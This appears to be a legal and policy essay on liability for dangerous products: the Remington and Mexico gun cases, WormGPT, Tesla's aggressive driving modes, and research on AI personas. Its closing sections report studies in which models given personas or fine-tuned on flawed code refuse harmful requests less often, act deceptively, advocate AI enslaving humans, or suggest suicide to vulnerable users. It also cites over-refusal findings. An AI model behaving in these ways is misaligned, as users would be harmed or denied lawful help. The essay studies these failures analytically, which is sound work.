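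The Act has an exception for a company that knowingly violates a state or federal law on the sale or marketing of guns. Stanford Law School notes that the violation must also have proximately caused the injury, so the connection can't be too remote. The families argued that Remington's advertising violated Connecticut's general law against unfair trade practices.

In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court let that claim go ahead by a vote of 4 to 3 (Day Pitney, *Soto v. Bushmaster*, 2019). Writing for the majority in *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC*, Palmer (2019) rejected most of the case. Selling semiautomatic rifles to civilians, which was legal at the time, didn't make the companies responsible for later crimes. The court allowed only the theory that they had promoted the rifle for "offensive, military style combat missions", which no civilian can lawfully carry out. Two federal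 appeals courts had earlier read the exception more narrowly, so the same claim might have failed elsewhere.

Remington's best-known advertisement, which showed the rifle with the line "Consider your man card reissued", isn't among the eight examples of advertising that Palmer lists. One listed advertisement showed a close-up of a rifle and the words "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered." Others showed soldiers on patrol or called the rifle "the ultimate combat weapons system". The difference matters because the "man card" line appeals to masculinity, which isn't a crime, while the "bow down" line at least describes using the rifle against people. Even that line contains no instruction to attack civilians, and a jury could have taken it as a fantasy about war or self-defense.

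The case never reached a jury. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Remington's appeal in November 2019, Remington went bankrupt, and in February 2022 its insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million. The settlement does not prove that the advertising led to the massacre, though people often cite it as proof. Insurers may settle because they fear damaging documents or a jury sympathetic to the families, whatever they think of the evidence on causation.

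The families never had to prove that Lanza had seen the advertisements, or that he would have acted differently without them. His mother had bought the rifle in 2010, when he was 17. The families said he had dreamed of joining the Army Rangers and was therefore especially susceptible to military advertising. They also pointed out that he had picked this rifle from a collection that included at least three handguns, a shotgun and two bolt-action rifles. But by their own account, he also chose it because it could kill many people quickly, and he could have known that without seeing an advertisement. Taft's *Questionable Strategy* notes that the court warned that proving the causal link might be a "Herculean task".

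In an earlier California case, the gun maker Navegar had advertised an assault pistol as having "excellent resistance to finger prints", which sounds like an appeal to criminals. The state's supreme court ruled for Navegar in 2001, partly because nobody had evidence that the gunman had ever seen its advertising.

The *Grokster* rule is much easier for plaintiffs to satisfy. The film studios had to show that the companies intended infringement and that their users had infringed, but they didn't have to link each illegal download to an advertisement. The Court treated distributing the software with that intention as part of the wrong. If this rule had applied to the Sandy Hook families' case, they could have focused on what Remington intended its advertising to do and largely avoided the question of what Lanza had seen.

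### Mexico's suit against gun makers

Mexico tried to hold American gun companies responsible for weapons that reach its drug cartels. It argued that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales, which would bring the case within the exception to the gun immunity law. It accused them of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, and of designing and marketing some guns to appeal to cartel members. Some of the guns had Spanish names or pictures from Mexican history.

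The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico hadn't identified specific illegal sales that the manufacturers had aided, and failing to stop bad dealers doesn't count as aiding them. The marketing argument failed because many law-abiding people also buy military-style rifles, and the guns with Spanish names may appeal to law-abiding Hispanic Americans. The Court didn't decide whether a general consumer protection law like Connecticut's fits the exception, so the theory in the Bushmaster case remains open.

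Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* connects this decision with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack even though terrorists had used their platforms. Both decisions make it hard to sue a company that serves the general public and does too little to stop customers who misuse its service. This matters for AI because *Grokster* is a copyright rule, so someone who loses money to an AI-written fraud would usually have to sue for aiding and abetting or under a consumer protection law.

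### A chatbot sold to criminals

WormGPT, a chatbot that appeared in 2023, is the best-known AI product sold for crime. Its seller charged a subscription and advertised it on hacking forums as a ChatGPT alternative that would help with illegal work. Buyers could use it for tasks such as writing convincing fraudulent emails.

Such a seller is in a worse position than StreamCast, which never told the public that its software was for breaking the law. The seller advertises the unlawful purpose and draws customers who share it from the forum. The First Amendment doesn't protect the seller, because the seller is proposing illegal activity. A law modeled on the Hoffman Estates ordinance would cover the product under its "marketed for use" language, even if the underlying model were ordinary.

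The seller could argue that WormGPT also has lawful uses, such as writing poems. That would matter if the case depended only on the product's capabilities, but *Sony* doesn't protect a company whose own statements show an unlawful purpose. Changing the advertising later wouldn't erase those statements. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in August 2023 that WormGPT's seller had begun to present it as merely unrestricted and to block some subjects, including ransomware. The defendants in *Grokster* similarly wanted the courts to consider only current versions of their software, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument because past encouragement can show why a company distributes a product.

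Intent is easy to prove here, but a victim would still have trouble winning damages. The victim would need to find an anonymous seller and show that the fraudster had used this chatbot. Prosecutors have it easier if a statute makes the sale itself a crime, as drug equipment laws do, because they don't need to trace a particular fraud to the chatbot.

The seller's intent also doesn't automatically extend to the company that made the underlying model. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that newer tools sold under the WormGPT name ran on xAI's Grok and on a model from the French company Mistral. Neither xAI nor Mistral is known to have promoted that use. Under the reasoning in the Mexico case, they wouldn't be liable for supplying a general model that a criminal seller then misused, unless they knew about the seller and deliberately helped.

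### A general model sold as "uncensored"

Suppose a company offers a general chatbot to the public, advertises it as "uncensored", and gives it few safeguards. Its terms of use forbid crime. Some customers use it for fraud, but others use it to write erotic fiction, argue about politics or test the security of their own computers. The kind of evidence used in *Grokster* looks much weaker here.

| Evidence | Chatbot sold to criminals | General model sold as "uncensored" |
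|---|---|---|
| Advertised use | Fraud or hacking | No particular use |
| Customers the seller wants | People planning crimes | People whom other chatbots refuse, for good or bad reasons |
| Few safeguards | Confirms the stated purpose | Not enough without other evidence of intent |
| Revenue | Mostly from criminals | From all subscribers |
| Lawful uses | Possible, but not what the seller promotes | Many, and probably most of the use |

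The row on customers matters most. Napster's former users were a known market for infringement, since 87% of the files on its network were copyrighted. People whom mainstream chatbots have refused are a much more mixed group. *RefusalBench* found that some chatbots refuse many harmless requests, so many of these people have done nothing wrong. A court therefore can't infer that a company wants to attract criminals from its offer to serve everyone whom other chatbots have refused.

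A plaintiff could answer that "uncensored" is a code word that criminals understand, and that a company that removes safeguards against every kind of request knows some of the requests will be criminal. The *Grokster* opinion gives this argument some support, because the Court counted suggestive product names as evidence. But those names recalled Napster, which courts had already found to be facilitating infringement. "Uncensored" has no such specific association and is closer to Sony's "build a library", which described both legal and illegal copying.

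Where the company advertises could settle the matter. The word "uncensored" on a website for novelists suggests fiction, while on a forum for trading stolen credit cards it suggests fraud. The Hoffman Estates guidelines worked in this way, by looking at what the shop had put next to the pipes. Other evidence could also turn the general model into an easier case:

- an advertisement that shows the chatbot writing a fraudulent email
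- internal messages about winning customers whom rivals banned for crime
- support staff who help a customer after learning that the project is illegal

A careful seller can avoid all of these. It can also suspend a few abusive accounts and send warnings, which helped Cox even though it cut off very few customers. Inducement liability works best against sellers who are open about their purpose, and it gives everyone else a reason to keep their advertising vague. Vague advertising has some value because it makes a tool harder for criminals to find, but it doesn't make the model any safer.

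A stricter rule that made the word "uncensored" enough for liability would also give companies reason to refuse more lawful requests and to stop telling customers accurately what a product allows. The word often truthfully describes a lawful product, so a state that punished its use would have to satisfy the later steps of the *Central Hudson* test.

### Whether immunity covers what an AI writes

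The general model's seller might also invoke Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for information that others provide and is in dispute in the Grok lawsuits. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as such information.

Section 230 doesn't protect a service that helps to develop the unlawful content. The user of a fraud-writing chatbot supplies a sentence or two and the model composes the rest, so the company seems at least partly responsible for creating the text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection for this reason, but his remark wasn't a ruling. The company could argue that the model only recombines the user's request and text that other people wrote. The suits over companion chatbots have raised the separate question of whether the output is protected speech.

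Even if courts accepted the Section 230 defense, it wouldn't help in every kind of case. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, so it wouldn't protect the seller of a chatbot for criminals from federal charges. It also doesn't limit intellectual property law, so it doesn't affect claims like Disney's against MiniMax. Nor does it protect a company's own words, including its advertisements. A suit over misleading or unlawful advertising could therefore go ahead before courts decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the advertising contributed to the harm.

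## Cars with aggressive driving modes

Inducement law deals with what buyers do with a product. But when a car's software drives it through a stop sign, the product itself breaks the rule, and the buyer may only have picked a setting. Tesla, Musk's car company, sells Full Self-Driving (FSD) software that steers, brakes and changes lanes while a driver watches the road, and the driver can choose how aggressively it drives. FSD is the closest precedent for a chatbot with an "Unhinged" mode, because in both cases the customer picks a less restrained mode from a menu and the seller decides what that mode does.

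### From "Assertive" to "Mad Max"

In October 2021 Tesla gave the drivers testing FSD a choice of profiles called "Chill", "Average" and "Assertive". According to the on-screen description, a car in "Assertive" would follow other cars more closely and change lanes more often. It might also perform rolling stops, slowing down at a stop sign without halting.

Tesla now offers five driving profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". It introduced them with FSD version 14 in 2025 and at the same time removed a setting that let drivers cap the car's speed, according to a Chinese-language report from IT之家, *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). A profile therefore determines both the car's speed and how it behaves around other cars. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has indicated that the company does not plan to restore the setting.

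Owners complain that the profiles change between updates. Some find "Standard" too fast, while others say "Mad Max" sometimes drives below the speed limit. A regulator who relied on the profiles' names would misjudge some of them, and the same could easily happen with a chatbot mode that the developer keeps adjusting.

### The rolling-stop recall

Tesla added the rolling stop in an update on October 20, 2020, a year before the profile menu. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company listed seven conditions for the function to work:

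1. The driver had enabled it in the FSD profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
3. The car was traveling below 5.6 miles per hour.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

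If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The rolling stop was therefore a deliberate choice, not a malfunction, as The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* pointed out. Tesla's engineers had tried to limit it to moments when it looked safe, and many human drivers do the same thing less carefully. The company knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the feature.

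NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, met Tesla about the function on January 10 and 19, 2022. On January 20, Tesla decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had the software. US law requires a recall when a car violates a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect. Tesla used the second ground, telling owners in a letter titled *Important Safety Recall* that it had found such a defect under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The Act defines safety as protection against an unreasonable risk of accidents, including risks that come from a car's design, so a feature can be a defect even when it works as its engineers intended.

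The repair was a software update that switched the function off. Tesla planned to start sending it to cars in early February and to mail letters to owners on March 28. Many owners would therefore have had the repair before the letter arrived. *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign*, a page on an independent recall website, lists a completion rate of 100%. Ordinary recalls rarely get close to that, because owners have to take the car to a workshop.

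The recall removed only one behavior from "Assertive" mode. Tesla could keep the name, the short following distance and the frequent lane changes. The recall was also voluntary, at least formally, so no court ruled on whether NHTSA could have forced it.

### Why NHTSA didn't need a crash

A regulator who calls a design unreasonably risky usually has to argue about how much risk is reasonable. For stop signs, legislators had already decided this. As Hill (2022) noted when the recall was announced, a stop sign requires a complete stop. Tesla's seven conditions amounted to an argument that a slow, careful roll is safe enough, but traffic law makes no exception for one.

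NHTSA also did not have to wait for someone to get hurt. In a 1977 case about steering parts in General Motors cars, a federal appeals court held that the government can act before injuries occur because the Act's purpose is to prevent them. And because the forbidden behavior was in the software, NHTSA did not have to determine whether a company's marketing had changed what people did, a question the FTC had struggled with over Joe Camel.

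Still, traffic law applies to drivers, and NHTSA doesn't enforce it. The clear rule helped only because the agency was willing to treat the violation as a fault in Tesla's design, which it has been less willing to do with speeding.

### What NHTSA has done about "Mad Max"

Tesla released its "Mad Max" driving mode in mid-October 2025. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* quotes the release note, which described "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than in "Hurry", the next most aggressive profile. Tesla also reposted a message praising the mode's pace through traffic, according to EVMagz. Drivers soon posted accounts of speeding. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relays reports of cars going at least 15 miles per hour over the limit and failing to stop at stop signs. These reports are anecdotal, and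 nobody has published a count.

On October 24, NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla about its "Mad Max" mode and that the human driver is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (Reuters, *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, 2025). The agency has since announced no recall or separate investigation of the mode.

This request is separate from a larger investigation that NHTSA had opened on October 7, before the mode existed, though people often confuse the two. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million Teslas and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In most of the reports, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Here too NHTSA regards the driver as responsible, so it is asking whether FSD makes these moves too suddenly for an attentive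 driver to prevent them.

By December the agency had 80 reports, and it sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) defines the suspected defect as mistakes with traffic signals, signs and lane markings, including at railroad crossings. It doesn't mention speeding or "Mad Max". Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026, but the company kept asking for more time, once on the day before a deadline, according to Electrek (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for the last answers to April 13. The agency doesn't appear to have closed the investigation or moved it to the next stage since. NHTSA records show that it did advance a separate investigation into how FSD handles poor visibility.

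The December letter shows what a regulator with legal powers can find out. NHTSA asked how many miles cars had driven each month with FSD engaged, which would let it calculate an incident rate. It can fine Tesla up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer. No US agency routinely collects comparable figures for chatbots. But although NHTSA requested dozens of details about each incident, it didn't ask which profile the driver had chosen. Unless Tesla volunteers that information, the agency may be unable to tell whether cars crash more often in "Mad Max" than in "Sloth". Even with that information, it would have to allow for the fact that people in a hurry are more likely to choose "Mad Max".

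### Why speeding was harder than rolling stops

Custom may partly explain why NHTSA treated the two modes differently. Ordinary cruise control lets a driver set a speed above the limit, and police often ignore a small excess. Tesla also described the modes differently. It told drivers that "Assertive" might perform rolling stops, which are a specific violation, but a car can drive at "higher speeds" than it would in another profile without breaking the limit. The clarity of the law can't explain NHTSA's different treatment, because a speed limit is as clear as a stop sign.

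Neither reason is very satisfying. The driver who chose "Assertive" was just as responsible for the car in 2022, and Tesla had to remove the rolling stop anyway. NHTSA has also treated speed as part of a defect. In February 2023, under pressure from the agency, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars partly because FSD didn't always follow speed limits, as Fortune (2023) reported.

For now, drivers bear the consequences. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that police issued a public warning after a Colorado driver caught speeding blamed the software. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Tesla's Full Self-Driving exceeded the limit in most of the 30-kilometer-per-hour zones in a Belgian road safety group's test around Brussels.

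In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed through active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists only four incidents among roughly 1,000 cars, and no crashes. The agency has until about January 21, 2027, to decide whether to open an investigation, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). If it opens one, it will have to decide whether speeding by itself is a defect, and it won't be able to rely on a driver's duty to supervise because the cars have no driver.

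A chatbot is in some ways closer to the driverless taxi, because the user writes the request but can't correct the answer while the model is producing it. Musk argues that Grok's users are responsible for what they make, which is essentially NHTSA's argument about "Mad Max". This argument is weakest when the user has the least control over the result.

### How much a software recall can fix

Tesla could reliably fix the rolling stop because it was a feature the company could switch off. The 2023 recall also covered errors that Tesla had not designed as features, such as driving straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it cited 11 reports of cars using the wrong lane at an intersection, and one of the two errors it described was going straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla had changed the software a great deal since the recall,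 so these may have been new faults. But it is much harder to verify that an update has corrected a learned behavior than that it has turned off a feature.

Stop signs remain a problem. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that the car hit an 82-year-old man in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and that Tesla's own data confirm a driver assistance system was on. This system was not the function Tesla disabled in 2022, which worked only when the car detected no traffic nearby.

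AI products have both kinds of fault. An image editor's permission to generate nudity works much like a switch, and a company that runs the editor on its own servers can turn it off for every user in an afternoon. A chatbot's tendency to flatter disturbed users comes from training, and a regulator would need repeated tests to know whether a correction had worked. Neither correction reaches copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

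### California's case against Tesla's names

California challenged Tesla's marketing rather than how its cars drove. In November 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website had also claimed that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars needed constant supervision.

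Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech. The first argument has some merit as a criticism of the DMV, but the agency's inaction doesn't make a name any less misleading to buyers.

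Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in July 2025 (Liedtke, *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*) and ruled against Tesla. Cox reasoned that a typical buyer would expect a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" to travel safely without a person's constant attention, and that this expectation is wrong both technically and legally (Guessing Headlights, *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California*). Cox also accused Tesla of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026).

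Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on December 16, 2025, but softened the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and said it would suspend the sales license only if Tesla failed to deal with the name "Autopilot" within 60 days.

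California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla complied in time by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing. The company had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But Tesla sued the DMV in February 2026 to overturn the decision, as Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reported, and ArcaMax adds that it wants both names back. Some customers say Tesla's claims misled them, but in October a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a group in California, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

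The DMV took more than two years to decide on its accusations, while NHTSA got the rolling stop recalled ten days after its first meeting with Tesla. The DMV's naming decision also didn't require Tesla to change how the cars drive. It was still worthwhile, because a driver who believes the car can drive itself may stop watching the road.

California's reasoning wouldn't work against "Mad Max". A buyer who picks a profile with that name and gets a fast, aggressive ride hasn't been misled. The same is true of someone who buys a chatbot sold as "unhinged" and finds that it behaves that way. The Tesla decision is a better model for the opposite kind of claim, such as a company falsely advertising a companion app as safe for teenagers.

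### Britain's limits on advertising speed

British advertising rules cover even accurate claims about speed. Under the codes that the Advertising Standards Authority applies, a car advertisement may state performance figures as information, but speed or acceleration must not be its main message. A separate rule forbids advertisements that encourage unsafe or irresponsible driving.

In 2018 the ASA used the rule on unsafe driving against a Ford Mustang commercial. The commercial showed people frustrated by everyday life, set to Dylan Thomas's poem about raging against the dying of the light, and then the car. The ASA objected that it presented driving as a way to release anger, and told Ford not to show it again. The ASA based its decision on the commercial's mood, much as the Portman Group's bravado rule does for drinks, and not on anyone breaking a speed limit.

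A British advertisement that recommended "Mad Max" for its pace through traffic would probably break these rules. The ASA could have the advertisement withdrawn, but the profile would stay in the car. In the United States, a similar ban on truthful advertising would have to pass the *Central Hudson* test.

### Which AI harms have a line as clear as a stop sign

The stop sign was useful to NHTSA because an observer can see a violation without knowing the driver's motives, but few harmful AI outputs are that easy to identify.

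| Output | What the law already settles | What else a regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit image of a child | Illegal in most countries | Apparent age, in borderline cases |
| Realistic nude of an identifiable adult | Illegal to create in the UK without consent; the EU bans systems that make such images without consent | Whether the person consented |
| Instructions for breaking into a computer | Unauthorized access is a crime | Whether the user has permission |
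| Persuasive letter asking for money | Fraud is a crime | Whether its claims are true |
| Declaration of love to an adult user | Very little | How it affects the user |
| Insults from a rude persona | Very little, in most cases | Whether the user wanted them |

Image generators that produce child sexual abuse material on request are the closest parallel to cars with aggressive driving modes, because a regulator can condemn them without finding a victim or measuring how far the images spread. Generators that produce nudes of real adults are the next closest. Consent complicates these cases, but sellers can collect proof of it, as they are expected to do under the EU ban.

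The law clearly defines the crimes of hacking and fraud but has little on text that could help someone commit them. The same instructions can help a criminal break into a network or a company test its own. A rule against every such answer would be like limiting cars to 30 miles per hour on all roads.

Affection and rudeness involve no underlying offense, at least between a chatbot and an adult. A legislature could draw a line, as Oregon has done for simulated romance with minors, but it would have to accept that the line will sometimes be too strict, as the stop sign law is when a driver has to halt at an empty intersection. Most people put up with that because stopping takes only a few seconds. An adult who loses a chatbot companion's affection, or a novelist whose chatbot will no longer write a cruel character, gives up much more.

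## Experiments on how a persona changes a model's behavior

Rudeness is rarely illegal, so a rule against rude chatbots would be easier to justify if rudeness also made them dangerous. In a laboratory experiment, unlike in the Grok case, researchers can change the persona and nothing else. But most researchers who have run such experiments chose careless, manipulative or plainly harmful personas, which are very different from a chatbot that swears and tells jokes.

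### Characters described in the system prompt

The easiest way to give a model a persona is to describe a character in the system prompt. In 2023 Deshpande and colleagues found that assigning ChatGPT a persona could make its output more toxic.

Researchers have more recently tested whether personas also weaken refusals. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the murderous computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the clueless manager in *The Office*. The models ranged from small versions of Gemma and Qwen to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model also answered without a persona as a baseline. The safety test had 450 questions, some harmful and others that only sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python script (a computer program).

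At the start of a conversation, models with personas answered more harmful questions than the baseline did, but they also refused more harmless ones. So the personas made the models worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones, rather than simply more permissive. The paper plots these differences without giving percentages, so it is hard to say how large they were.

As conversations went on, the personas faded and the models again refused harmful questions about as often as the baseline. The personas faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes, than when they asked the character about its life. This fading does little to reduce the safety risk, because most users would meet the persona while it was still strong. The test conversations ran to more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of chats in a large real-world collection. Personas set by training may also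 last longer, since Maiya and colleagues found them harder to break than prompted ones.

The study probably overstates how dangerous the personas were, because it counted every answer as compliance unless the model explicitly declined. When the researchers asked how to "snipe" a local politician, a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott talked about exposing the politician as out of touch, and this harmless answer counted as compliance. Some answers were more worrying, such as when a larger Gemma model playing the vampire Lestat responded to a question about killing someone painfully by describing blows to pressure points.

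The baseline also had no system prompt, so some of the effect might come from adding text of any kind. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that even harmless memories of a user's life can weaken refusals in a model that has not been given a looser character. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of harmful test requests without such memories and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with them, depending on the memory software.

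In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) published percentages and included a neutral persona. They wrote 25 personas, each about 50 words long, based on the five traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They sent four models roughly 380 harmful requests on topics such as medicine, violence and hacking, and a separate program judged whether each answer was unsafe.

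Without a persona, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of the requests. With a persona low in conscientiousness (careless and impulsive), it gave unsafe answers to 41.4%. With the same persona, the rate was 42.0% for Gemma-3-27B, 35.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and 47.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. With a psychopathic persona, rates ranged from 27.6% to 53.3%. The personas ranked in a similar order from safest to most dangerous across the models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96.

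This is good evidence that an instructed persona can cause unsafe behavior beyond tone, at least in these models. It also suggests that someone could roughly predict the worst personas from their descriptions. But describing a careless or psychopathic person is close to instructing the model to ignore harm, so it isn't surprising that the models did. On the two Qwen models, one single-trait persona was slightly more dangerous than the careless one, and its place in the numbering suggests that its trait was low agreeableness, the one closest to rudeness. If so, a disagreeable persona can make a model more dangerous as well as rude. xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, which blamed instructions about attitude, would be consistent with this.

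Anyone can download the four models, and Li and colleagues tested each request in a single exchange. A company that runs its own chatbot can add filters that would catch some of these answers whatever the persona. Two models that reason at length before answering still gave unsafe answers to 21.5% and 23.3% of requests when the persona was in the system prompt.

### One persona, two safety records

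Li and colleagues also imposed the personas in two other ways. In one, they added five harmless sample dialogues to the description. In the other, called activation steering, they kept the prompt unchanged and altered the model's internal activity as it wrote. They calculated the average difference between the activity that high-trait and low-trait text produced, then shifted the model's activity in that direction.

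The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across the personas.

| Model | Description in the system prompt | Description plus sample dialogues | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Li and colleagues gave Llama a dutiful, kind persona, high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness. The model gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of requests when they described the persona in the prompt, and to 81.8% when they used steering. Steering might simply have been the stronger treatment, so they adjusted it until the persona was about equally noticeable under both methods on harmless prompts, but the gap remained. With a careless persona, the model was somewhat safer under steering than under prompting, giving unsafe answers to 29.5% of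 requests when steered.

The researchers' partial explanation is that, inside Llama, the direction for conscientiousness points away from the direction associated with refusing, so steering the model towards conscientiousness also steers it away from refusal. The reversal appeared again in a reasoning model from DeepSeek. On Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, the choice of persona to steer towards made little difference.

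Companies don't usually use activation steering to give a chatbot its character, so the 81.8% figure isn't a reason for alarm about the polite assistants now on sale. It does create a problem for a rule that approves or bans personas by their description, because "conscientious and agreeable" described both the safe version and the unsafe one. A regulator would have to test the finished product, and retest it if the company changed how it produces the persona.

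### Emergent misalignment

Training can change a model's character by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, from early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, according to the abstract, which Willison (2025) reproduced. On eight open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this spread from a narrow task to unrelated subjects emergent misalignment.

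Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough. The model may have picked up the character its answers implied. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, but providing them for a class doesn't suggest malice.

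Other researchers have since produced the effect more reliably. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used three new datasets and got misaligned answers 40% of the time, up from 6% in earlier small models. The answers were coherent 99% of the time, up from 69%. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including a model with only half a billion parameters.

These percentages are hard to compare between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they depend on the model, the training data, the AI judge that scores the answers and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. It also found that models with the same score on the eight standard questions can misbehave in different ways. A model can pass the usual tests yet misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data, so passing doesn't prove that the training did no damage.

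Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that a model's character and conduct are connected. But it starts with training a model on examples that would harm a user who relied on them. A company that trains a chatbot to be sarcastic isn't doing the same thing unless its sarcastic examples also contain bad advice.

### Models trained to refuse less

Refusing few requests and having a bad character are separate traits in a model. Betley, Warncke and Sztyber-Betley (2026) and other researchers compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests, but they misbehaved across many unrelated subjects. The models trained to comply carried out harmful requests but did not show the same broad misbehavior.

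OpenAI reached a similar result with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. The company removed refusals from the training data and then rewarded the model for answering everything. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this version scored 7% on a misalignment test. The bad answers came from a few narrow areas, and the model wasn't malicious in general.

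That is the closest laboratory equivalent to a general chatbot sold as uncensored, and it gives some support to sellers who say that refusing less doesn't make a model evil. The model still isn't safe, because it will answer a request for help with a crime. In one of the narrow areas, it also sometimes suggested suicide to a vulnerable user, who may not have been asking for anything harmful. A seller who removes refusals therefore needs to check how the model treats people in distress as well as how it responds to people with bad intentions.

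OpenAI also trained this version on incorrect answers, and it became about as misaligned as a normal GPT-4o trained on the same data. The usual safety training offered little protection against the effect.

### Persona features inside models

OpenAI looked inside a model for signs of a persona that could carry harmful behavior from one subject to another. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. It compared the features before and after bad training and found several that it called "misaligned persona" features. One, for a toxic persona, most strongly controlled emergent misalignment and could help predict which models would show it.

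OpenAI found that misaligned reasoning models occasionally mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. A small amount of further training on good data could reverse the misalignment, even when that data was unrelated to the original bad examples. The company suggests using persona features as an early warning of misalignment.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied what they called persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. A shift along one of these directions can predict a change in the model's behavior. Developers could measure these shifts to check whether training for a new personality has also moved the model towards a trait they don't want.

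Outsiders generally can't run these checks on commercial models because the checks need access to the model's internals. A rule could require the developer to run them, but the finding so far concerns toxic personas and doesn't establish that an irreverent persona activates the same features.

Training a model into misalignment also differs from asking it to play a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found that models trained on insecure code gave answers that bunched near the top of the rating scale, while ordinary models playing toxic characters gave more structured answers. The change looked more like damage to the model's ability to represent different characters than like a performance of one. So a company can't assume that a persona it tested by prompting will behave the same way once it is trained into the model.

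### Personas that spread beyond their mode

A persona's traits can reach users who didn't pick it, so a seller can't assume that a crude persona is harmless just because it is optional. OpenAI discovered this by accident after training ChatGPT to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality with rewards that happened to favor metaphors about goblins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the habit grew over several generations of models.

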